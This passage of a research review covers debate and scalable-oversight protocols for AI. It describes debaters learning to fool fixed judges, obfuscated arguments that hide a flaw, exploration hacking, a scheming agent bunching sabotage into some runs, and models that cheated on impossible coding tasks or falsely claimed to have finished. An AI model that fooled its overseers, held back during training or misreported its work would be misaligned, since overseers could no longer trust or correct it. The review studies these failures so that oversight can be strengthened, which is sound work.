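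The evidence from this experiment is preliminary. The published curves come from one run of each protocol, and the researchers put more effort into the prompts for debate than into those for the version without a critic. When they used the Qwen model itself as the judge, all the protocols produced similar accuracy. That judge was almost always right at the start, so a critic could not help it much.

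### Selecting answers instead of training

Reinforcement learning is expensive, so Arcadia Alignment looked for a cheaper way to predict its effects. Its researchers had Claude Sonnet 4.6 write 50 solutions to each problem and 50 critiques of each solution, and a weaker model judged every pair. They then simulated training by selecting the outputs that the judge favoured. If a solution ranks k-th from the bottom among N, the probability that it is the best of n random draws is

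(k/N)ⁿ − ((k − 1)/N)ⁿ.

For the top solution of 50, this probability is 2% with one draw and about 18% with ten. The researchers could therefore apply different amounts of pressure to the proposer and the critic without generating new text. They selected critiques the same way, but favoured those that most reduced the judge's confidence in the solution.

The main results cover 28 problems in programming, visual puzzles and formal proofs. On the programming problems, selecting solutions without a critic made the judge more confident and the solutions less accurate, much as in Kenton's one-player training. A critic reduced this effect. A rebuttal raised accuracy further on programming and puzzles but lowered it on the proofs. The gain on programming and puzzles was larger than the gain from giving the proposer more tokens to think with.

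However, selecting the strongest critiques made almost no difference compared with an ordinary critic. In a follow-up analysis, having many critiques did help, but mostly because averaging the judge's scores over them made the estimate less noisy. On most tasks, picking the most damaging critique added little further benefit.

If this result also held in training, developers could use a fixed critic and avoid most of the difficulties of training two roles at once. Kenton and colleagues found the opposite in preliminary runs, where debate with a fixed critic did no better than training without a critic. Both results may be right, because selection differs from training in two ways. It can only pick from solutions the model already writes, and it treats each problem separately. In training, a proposer can gradually learn habits that get past a fixed critic on every problem. Arcadia Alignment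 acknowledges both differences and says its sample is too small to detect minor benefits from a stronger critic.

### Saturation, strength and constraints

The three projects differ in several ways that could explain their results:

| | Kenton and colleagues | Wells and colleagues | Arcadia Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proposer and critic | Gemini 2.5 Flash-class | Qwen3-30B-A3B | Claude Sonnet 4.6, in the main test |
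| Judge | Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | Llama 3.1 8B, or the Qwen model | Qwen3.6-35B, in the main test |
| Tasks | Mathematics with room to improve | Easier mathematics, largely saturated | Problems the proposer usually failed |
| Optimisation | Training | Training | Selection |
| Limits on the critic | 50 to 150 words | 768 tokens per response | Up to three paragraphs, no conceding |
| Accuracy of solutions | Higher peak, then stable | Rose during training | Usually higher with a critic |
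| Effect of training or selecting the critic | Better than a frozen critic in early runs | Critic learned to fool the judge | No clear gain |

Kenton and colleagues attribute the different outcome of Wells's experiment partly to saturation, meaning that the Qwen model could already solve most of its problems. They think this led Wells's group to weaken the model by limiting how long it could reason. Saturation could also train the critic to attack correct solutions, because when nearly every solution is right, the critic has few real mistakes to find and no other way to increase its reward.

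But this can't be the whole explanation, because Kenton's critic came to dominate the debates when its length wasn't limited, on problems that weren't saturated. The strict word limit probably matters at least as much. Judge strength may matter too, since Kenton's weakened judge was easily swayed by invented objections. To separate these causes, researchers would have to train the same models on easy and hard problems, with and without the limit.

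### The case for training the judge

Kenton and Wells both kept the judge fixed while the debaters learned. Debate theory assumes a judge that is limited only in how much it can compute, but a fixed judge also has particular weaknesses that the debaters can learn to exploit. A 2026 study revisited the 2018 pixel experiment to see how much this matters. The researchers divided an image into 36 squares and showed the judge only 4. Instead of training debaters, they searched for the squares that would best serve each side. They also compared debate with consultancy, which the 2018 experiment had not done.

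In one part of the study, the judge was trained on random squares and then kept fixed. As the consultant searched harder for squares that would convince the judge, its answers became less accurate, by 3 to 23 points depending on the images. With debate, accuracy stayed about the same, and at full search strength it was 5 to 23 points higher than with consultancy. But debate was never more than 3 points better than averaging the judge's verdicts over random squares, which requires no skill from the debaters. Adding an opponent seems to have prevented the consultant from exploiting the judge, but it doesn't seem to have helped the judge reason beyond its own ability.

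In the other part, the judge kept learning from the squares the protocol produced. On handwritten digits, when the judge could also see which answer the consultant or first debater was defending, the chosen answers were right 94.4% of the time with consultancy and 93.4–94.1% with the two-turn debates. Debate lost its advantage because the judge was no longer easy to exploit.

The researchers conclude that future debate experiments should train the judge. Otherwise, a benefit that comes from protecting a naive judge could look like evidence that debate extends what any judge can oversee. The benefit Kenton and colleagues found may also have come from protecting a naive judge, since their judge never adapted to the model. If so, their results would be weaker evidence for the theory of debate, though no less useful to a developer with a fixed judge. Images are an imperfect test of debate, because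 the debaters couldn't present any reasoning and the opponent used two of the four squares. A judge that lacks computing power rather than information might gain more from arguments.

The study also found that the judge's training goal needs to be chosen carefully. In one version, the judge learned to say whether the first debater's answer was correct instead of naming the digit. Its training error fell steadily, but most of the resulting protocols chose the right digit only about 10% of the time, no better than guessing.

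Training a judge normally requires correct answers, which developers won't have for the tasks that most need oversight. The *Anthropic Fall 2023 Debate Progress Update*, whose judge learned alongside the debaters, proposed a test of whether this is a serious obstacle. Researchers would train the judge on many tasks with known answers, then freeze it and train debaters on a different kind of task. They would use the new task's answers only for scoring, to see whether the judge had learned to evaluate debates in general or only debates on the subjects it had practised.

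## From present experiments to stronger systems

Suppose a protocol helps a weak judge reach the right answer in a staged experiment. Before trusting the same protocol with a model that no expert can check, a developer has to accept at least four further premises:

1. Results on tasks with an answer key carry over to tasks without one.
2. The debater arguing for the truth keeps an advantage in long and difficult arguments.
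3. The judge makes no systematic mistakes that a debater could learn to exploit.
4. The results hold as the gap between the judge and the models grows.

Much of the criticism of these premises comes from people who want debate to work, including Geoffrey Irving, lead author of the 2018 proposal, and researchers at the UK government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI).

### Questions on which experts disagree

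AI developers hope that models will take over much of the research on making later models safe. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues argue in *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (2026) that this could produce convincing but badly mistaken safety assessments, even if no model sabotages the work. They call a task crisp if experts reliably agree on the right answer, as with proving a theorem, and fuzzy if reasonable experts may disagree. Some fuzzy tasks are easy to supervise, such as judging whether a photograph shows a bus, which almost anyone can do. The dangerous ones are those where human judgment is systematically flawed, such as deciding what an experiment on one model implies about the next.

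Most tests of debate and critique use crisp tasks. Bowkis and colleagues argue that success on these tasks may not carry over to fuzzy ones. Debate narrows a hard question down to smaller ones that a person can settle, but some parts of a fuzzy question stay fuzzy. For example, a judge might have to decide how much an experiment on a deliberately misaligned model reveals about whether the next model is scheming (pursuing a hidden goal). Dividing the question still helps if each part is easier to judge than the whole, but nobody knows how often this is true of alignment research.

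Second, the answers to the parts can be hard to combine. For example, ten studies might each find a result that is twice as likely if a model is safe as if it is scheming. If the studies are independent, together they would raise the odds that the model is safe from even to 2¹⁰, or 1,024 to 1. If they all repeat the same evidence under one shared assumption, the odds would be only 2 to 1. A judge could find no mistake in any of the studies and still be far too confident. Bowkis and colleagues argue that existing protocols have no good way to handle such correlations.

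Models may also behave differently on the hardest tasks. Bowkis and colleagues cite tests with impossible coding tasks, in which Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat 45% of the time by default and GPT-5.5 falsely claimed in 29% of samples that it had finished. An experiment in which every problem has a solution wouldn't show how a judge copes with this kind of behaviour.

To test the protocols on more realistic work, Bowkis and colleagues suggest tasks that specialists can judge but other people can't, as in sandwiching. They also suggest research projects that finished after the model's training data ended, so that researchers know the results but the training data doesn't include them. Both would test research judgment better than exam questions do. But researchers can score only the questions that experts eventually agreed on, and those still in dispute may be different. Such experiments could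 make the first premise more plausible but wouldn't test it directly.

### One flaw in a thousand steps

In the prime-counting debate from 2018, Bob could always say which half of the range Alice had miscounted. After running debates on physics questions with people as both debaters and judges, Barnes and Christiano reported in *Debate update* (2020) that dishonest debaters can often construct arguments in which their opponent can't say which part is wrong.

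They called these obfuscated arguments. Both debaters know that the conclusion is wrong, but neither can find the mistake. If one step in a 1,000-step argument is false, the honest debater can say only that each step has a small chance of being wrong. A judge who checks 20 steps at random has a 2% chance of finding the false one. If 100 steps were false, the chance of finding at least one would be about 88%. Random checks therefore work on arguments that fail only when many steps are wrong, but they rarely catch the flaw in an argument that a single error can ruin.

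The judge can't simply distrust long arguments, because honest ones can be long too. When an honest debater defends a complicated true claim, the dishonest debater can reply that there must be a mistake somewhere. Checking a few steps usually won't help the judge tell an honest argument from an obfuscated one, because almost every step in the obfuscated argument is also right.

Barnes and Christiano illustrate this with RSA-2048, a huge number known to have factors that nobody can find. A debater who wants to deny that these factors exist picks a number X, then claims that there is no prime factor below X and that there is none above it. At least one of these claims must be false, but the opponent would have to find the factors to know which. This trick probably wouldn't fool a judge, who could learn that factoring is much harder than showing that factors exist. The physics arguments were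 harder to tell apart from honest ones.

To make them, the dishonest debater picks a supporting claim that would probably be true if the answer were right, and has about a 50% chance of being true if the answer is wrong. The debater argues that this claim implies the answer, then supports the claim in the same way. After many repetitions, a false answer rests on several false claims that sound reasonable, and even the debater doesn't know which claims are false.

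Barnes and Christiano concluded that debate can be trusted only when a random search would find a flaw, and that such arguments can't justify many important decisions. The 2018 result about PSPACE assumed debaters with unlimited computing power. If debaters can do only efficient computations, the class shrinks from PSPACE to MA, which contains problems whose answers have short proofs that a fast randomised procedure can check.

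This evidence comes from human debaters, so it doesn't show how often trained models would discover the strategy. The experiments with model debaters don't show this either, because most of the arguments were a few hundred words long, which left little room to hide one false step among a thousand.

### Making the prover find the mistake

An earlier protocol avoided obfuscation by requiring debaters to write out the whole argument in a form that people could check. For a large program, this would mean documenting how and why every piece of the code works, so debate would lose much of its efficiency. Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, keep the short path through the argument but change who has to find the flaw:

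1. Alice, the prover, divides her claim into smaller claims.
2. Bob, the estimator, assigns a probability to each of them.
3. Alice chooses one of Bob's probabilities and says whether it is too high or too low.
4. They debate that claim in the same way, until they reach one that a person can judge.

In the factoring example, Bob could give each of Alice's two claims a probability of 50%. Alice then has to say which probability is wrong and whether it is too high or too low, but she doesn't know where the factors are either. Not knowing where the flaw is therefore puts her at a disadvantage, although it protected her in ordinary debate.

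Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that an honest Bob can win on average against a dishonest Alice, using computing effort comparable to hers, even when her argument is obfuscated. They also prove that an honest Alice can win against any Bob, but only if she can divide the problem into claims she can solve and her argument is stable, meaning that small changes in the probabilities of those claims don't greatly change the probability of the conclusion.

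Requiring stability excludes some correct arguments. Suppose Alice's argument needs all 100 of its steps, and Bob gives each one a probability of 99% instead of 100%. If the steps are independent, the conclusion has a probability of only 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. To win, Alice would have to show that 99% is too low for some step, and human judges may not be precise enough to confirm this. An argument that needs only 60 of its 100 steps would hardly be affected.

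If Alice can't find a stable argument, the protocol rejects her claim even when it is true. Instability therefore makes the protocol less useful, perhaps much less, but doesn't make it accept falsehoods. In the 2020 physics debates, judges often had to be at least 99% confident about the smallest claims before they could favour the honest side, and such arguments look unstable. Alice needs only one stable argument for each true claim, but nobody knows how many important claims have one.

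An earlier preprint of the theorem contained an error in the main result because of how it defined stability. The July 2026 version corrects this by limiting changes in the overall probability of each smaller claim, where the original used conditional probabilities. Three of the current authors found and fixed the mistake.

### Mistakes that debaters can aim for

Random mistakes by the judge tend to cancel out over a long training run, but debaters can learn to exploit systematic ones. Formal results about debate usually leave this problem aside. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* points out that they define correctness by human judgments, so a theorem can hold even if those judgments are mistaken.

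Irving (2025), in *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, explored the less demanding assumption that people may answer a share ε of questions wrongly, and that nobody knows which ones. To make the debate safe against these errors, Irving lets Bob choose a rule that marks up to a share ε of all possible questions. Whenever the debate reaches a marked question, Bob can replace the human answer with his own. If both debaters have unlimited computing power, Alice can win only with an argument that would survive any set of errors of that size.

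The assumption that people are wrong about only a small share of questions depends on which questions are counted. People might be wrong about only 1% of the questions they normally meet, but trained debaters might steer almost every debate to those questions. Nearly every verdict could then be wrong, even though the assumption holds for the usual questions. Developers can see which questions trained debaters put to the judge, but they would still need to know how often people get those questions wrong.

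In the comments, Wei Dai asked how an experiment could measure ε when many questions have no known answer. He also worried that Bob could use his whole allowance on the few answers that matter to the debate at hand, which would defeat true claims as well as false ones. One suggestion in reply was to compare ordinary judgments with those of larger, more expert teams who have more time. Another was to raise ε until the protocol stops being useful, then lower it slightly. This would give the most protection possible while keeping the protocol useful, but that may be less than safety requires.

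*What Happens When They're Smarter Than Us?* (Voudouris, 2026) proposes debate before a jury to address the same problem. Voudouris argues that debaters can exploit a single judge's blind spots, and that using several judges helps if their errors are fairly uncorrelated. But if the judges share a bias, combining their votes can make the verdict worse.

*SLMJury* (2026) gives a formula for how correlation limits a panel. If each of K judges makes errors at a rate e, and the correlation between any two judges' errors is ρ, the variance of the panel's average error is

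e(1 − e)[1 + (K − 1)ρ] / K.

The average of three judges' scores has a third of the variance of one judge's score if their errors are uncorrelated, but 87% of it if the correlation is 0.8. The best panel of three small language models in that study scored 89.61%, compared with 89.55% for the best single judge, because the strongest judges made most of the same mistakes. Juries of models trained on similar data may therefore add little protection.

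There is some direct evidence that debate can reinforce what a judge already believes. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Claude Sonnet 4 read a debate on one question and then answered a related one. Its accuracy rose by 7.6 points when its instructions had given it a true general belief and fell by 9.1 points when the belief was false. Average accuracy across both groups hardly changed, so reporting only the average would have hidden the effect. People with mistaken beliefs improved in the same study, so debate doesn't necessarily reinforce human judges' mistakes.

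Experiments can test this premise more directly than the others. Researchers can have one debater use a rhetorical trick, run debates on questions with known answers, and count how often the trick changes the verdict. *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (2026) does this with human judges. It also cites earlier research in which even trained judges showed hindsight bias and anchoring, the tendency to stay too close to an initial figure, so training judges probably won't be enough to remove the problem. These tests can only cover tricks researchers have thought of, but a model in training can find others.

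### Ratings for overseers and the overseen

To predict what happens as models improve, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, treated oversight as a game between a Guard, which tries to oversee a Houdini, and the Houdini, which tries to escape. They had many pairs of models play and gave each model two Elo ratings for each game, one as Guard and one as Houdini. They then compared these ratings with the model's general ability, as measured by its Chatbot Arena Elo rating.

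They expected each relationship to have three parts. Below some minimum ability, a model can't play the game and its rating stays flat. Above that, the rating rises in a straight line until the model plays so well that further ability doesn't raise it. In a simple counting game with a known winning strategy, the ratings roughly followed this pattern.

In the debate game, the judge was the Guard and the two debaters were Houdinis. On TruthfulQA, stronger models made better judges, while the debaters' rating stayed about constant. The results were similar on QuALITY and PrOntoQA, but on BoolQ both ratings were mostly flat. Engels and colleagues expected the debaters' rating to stay flat because the debaters oppose each other, and the honest debater gains whatever ability the lying one does.

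This is encouraging for debate because a given judge did about as well against strong debaters as against weak ones, at least within the range of models tested. In another game, where one model hid a malicious change in a program and another inspected it, the attackers' ratings rose faster with ability than the inspectors' did. But debate judges' ratings rose because better models were used as judges. People don't improve with each new model, so a human judge would have to rely on debaters' ratings staying flat as their ability increases.

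### A chain of overseers

Engels and colleagues also considered replacing the human overseer with a chain of models. In nested scalable oversight, a trusted model oversees a somewhat stronger one. If this succeeds, the stronger model becomes trusted and oversees the next. The chain works only if every step does, so its chance of success is the product

p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ,

where each p is the Guard's chance of winning one step. More steps make each gap smaller but add more chances to fail.

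Here is an imaginary game in which ratings rise point for point with general ability and a Guard has a lead of 400 points over an equally capable Houdini. The first Guard is 400 points less capable than the final model:

| Steps | Guard's lead at each step | Chance of winning each step | Chance that the whole chain works |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 points | 50% | 50% |
| 2 | 200 points | 76% | 58% |
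| 4 | 300 points | 85% | 52% |

Two steps work better here than either one or four. If the Houdini has the advantage when both models are equally capable, a single step appears to be best.

Engels and colleagues used the lines fitted to their own games to estimate the chance of success with the best number of steps and a general gap of 400 points. The estimate was 51.7% for debate and between 9.4% and 13.5% for the other three games. The debate figure is close to no useful oversight, because a judge who picks a side at random is right half the time. Random play almost never wins the other games, so debate's higher rate doesn't show that it works better. All four rates fall further for stronger models.

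These estimates also depend on assumptions that may fail. Engels and colleagues simulated each step separately, so their results leave out errors that build up along the chain. They prompted models to deceive instead of training them to, and assumed that debaters wouldn't secretly cooperate against the judge. Chatbot Arena ratings reflect which answers people like as well as ability. Most importantly, a line fitted to existing models can't predict when debaters will acquire a new strategy, such as obfuscation.

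Researchers can at least test the prediction on the stronger models that have appeared since the study, by having them play the same games and checking whether the debaters' line stays flat. A flat line would be weak evidence about systems far beyond the tested range, but a clear rise would be an early warning.

### The premises in a safety case

A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025) sets out what a developer would have to show to base such a case on debate. The system is an AI agent that does research for its developer in a data centre with no outside connection. It might work for 12 hours, return something like a research paper, and then be reset. The sketch assumes that the agent isn't extremely superhuman and that a few errors can't do much harm.

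The argument rests on four claims, and UK AISI gives the evidence that each would need:

| Claim | Evidence needed | What experiments could test |
|---|---|---|
| Training has brought the debaters close to their best play | Proof that efficient models can play this well, and signs that training has converged | Whether further training still improves their play |
| At their best play, the agent errs on at most a share ε of cases | Proof that the protocol works, stable arguments and judges without large systematic errors | Human errors on questions with known answers, and whether obfuscated or unstable arguments appear |
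| The error rate stays low during use | Continued training on debates about the agent's work | Whether the retraining is frequent enough |
| So few errors can't cause unacceptable harm | An estimate of how many bad actions serious sabotage would take | How many bad actions the safeguards miss |

The first claim needs evidence that the debaters aren't holding back, which accuracy tests don't provide. A model might avoid a strong argument during training so that training doesn't reinforce it, a behavior called exploration hacking. The debaters could then seem to have finished learning even though they could argue better. One proposed check is to keep one debater fixed and train its opponent further, then see whether the fixed debater starts to lose. UK AISI acknowledges that no robust method exists yet.

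The second claim involves most of the difficulties with answer keys, obfuscation and judge error. The sketch defines the correct conclusion of a debate as the result of an imagined computation that follows every possible argument and counterargument and consults simulated human judges on all of them. The protocol is supposed to reach nearly the same result by following a single path. Theorists may be able to prove that it does, but they can't prove that the full computation would find the truth. Some false claims may survive even a complete debate, for instance if a debater uses a term in different senses in different parts of the argument. Prover-estimator debate doesn't prevent this. UK AISI also left blank the space for evidence that arguments are stable.

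A low average error rate may also be less reassuring than it seems. Suppose an agent takes 1,000 actions per run and 1% are bad, an average of 10 per run, but serious sabotage requires 30 bad actions in the same run. If bad actions occur independently, a run with 30 is practically impossible. But a scheming agent could take 30 bad actions in every third run and none in the others, with the same average. The sketch tries to prevent this by resetting the data centre and isolating runs, though UK AISI notes that copies of the same system might still coordinate.

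UK AISI doesn't think anyone can make a strong safety argument this way with current techniques. It wants experiments on whether training reliably produces good play, whether obfuscated arguments appear in practice, and which systematic errors people make. Most of the existing evidence comes from QuALITY and protocols that divide a question only a few times, so it is relevant to only a small part of such an argument.

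### Production use

Frontier laboratories may already rely on AI for the kind of research the sketch describes. According to *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, Anthropic reported that Claude "leads" 26% of its research and development work as of August 2026. Under this definition, Claude completes most of a task from a general request, and a person supervises and approves the result but doesn't have to understand it.

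According to the same paper, no production use of scalable oversight protocols had been documented as of October 2026, though companies don't publish everything they do. Some AI is certainly being used to review AI. A pseudonymous OpenAI researcher wrote that staff have little choice but to ask another copy of a model to read the first one's output. But asking a second model for a review is different from using a protocol whose effect on the judge has been measured.

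*Comprehension Audits* also argues that the volume of AI output may overwhelm human reviewers long before the output becomes too difficult for experts to understand. Nearly all the experiments with human judges measured accuracy per question, and some gave judges 20 minutes or more to check an answer. A protocol could pass such a test and still be far too slow for a laboratory where hundreds of agents write code all day.
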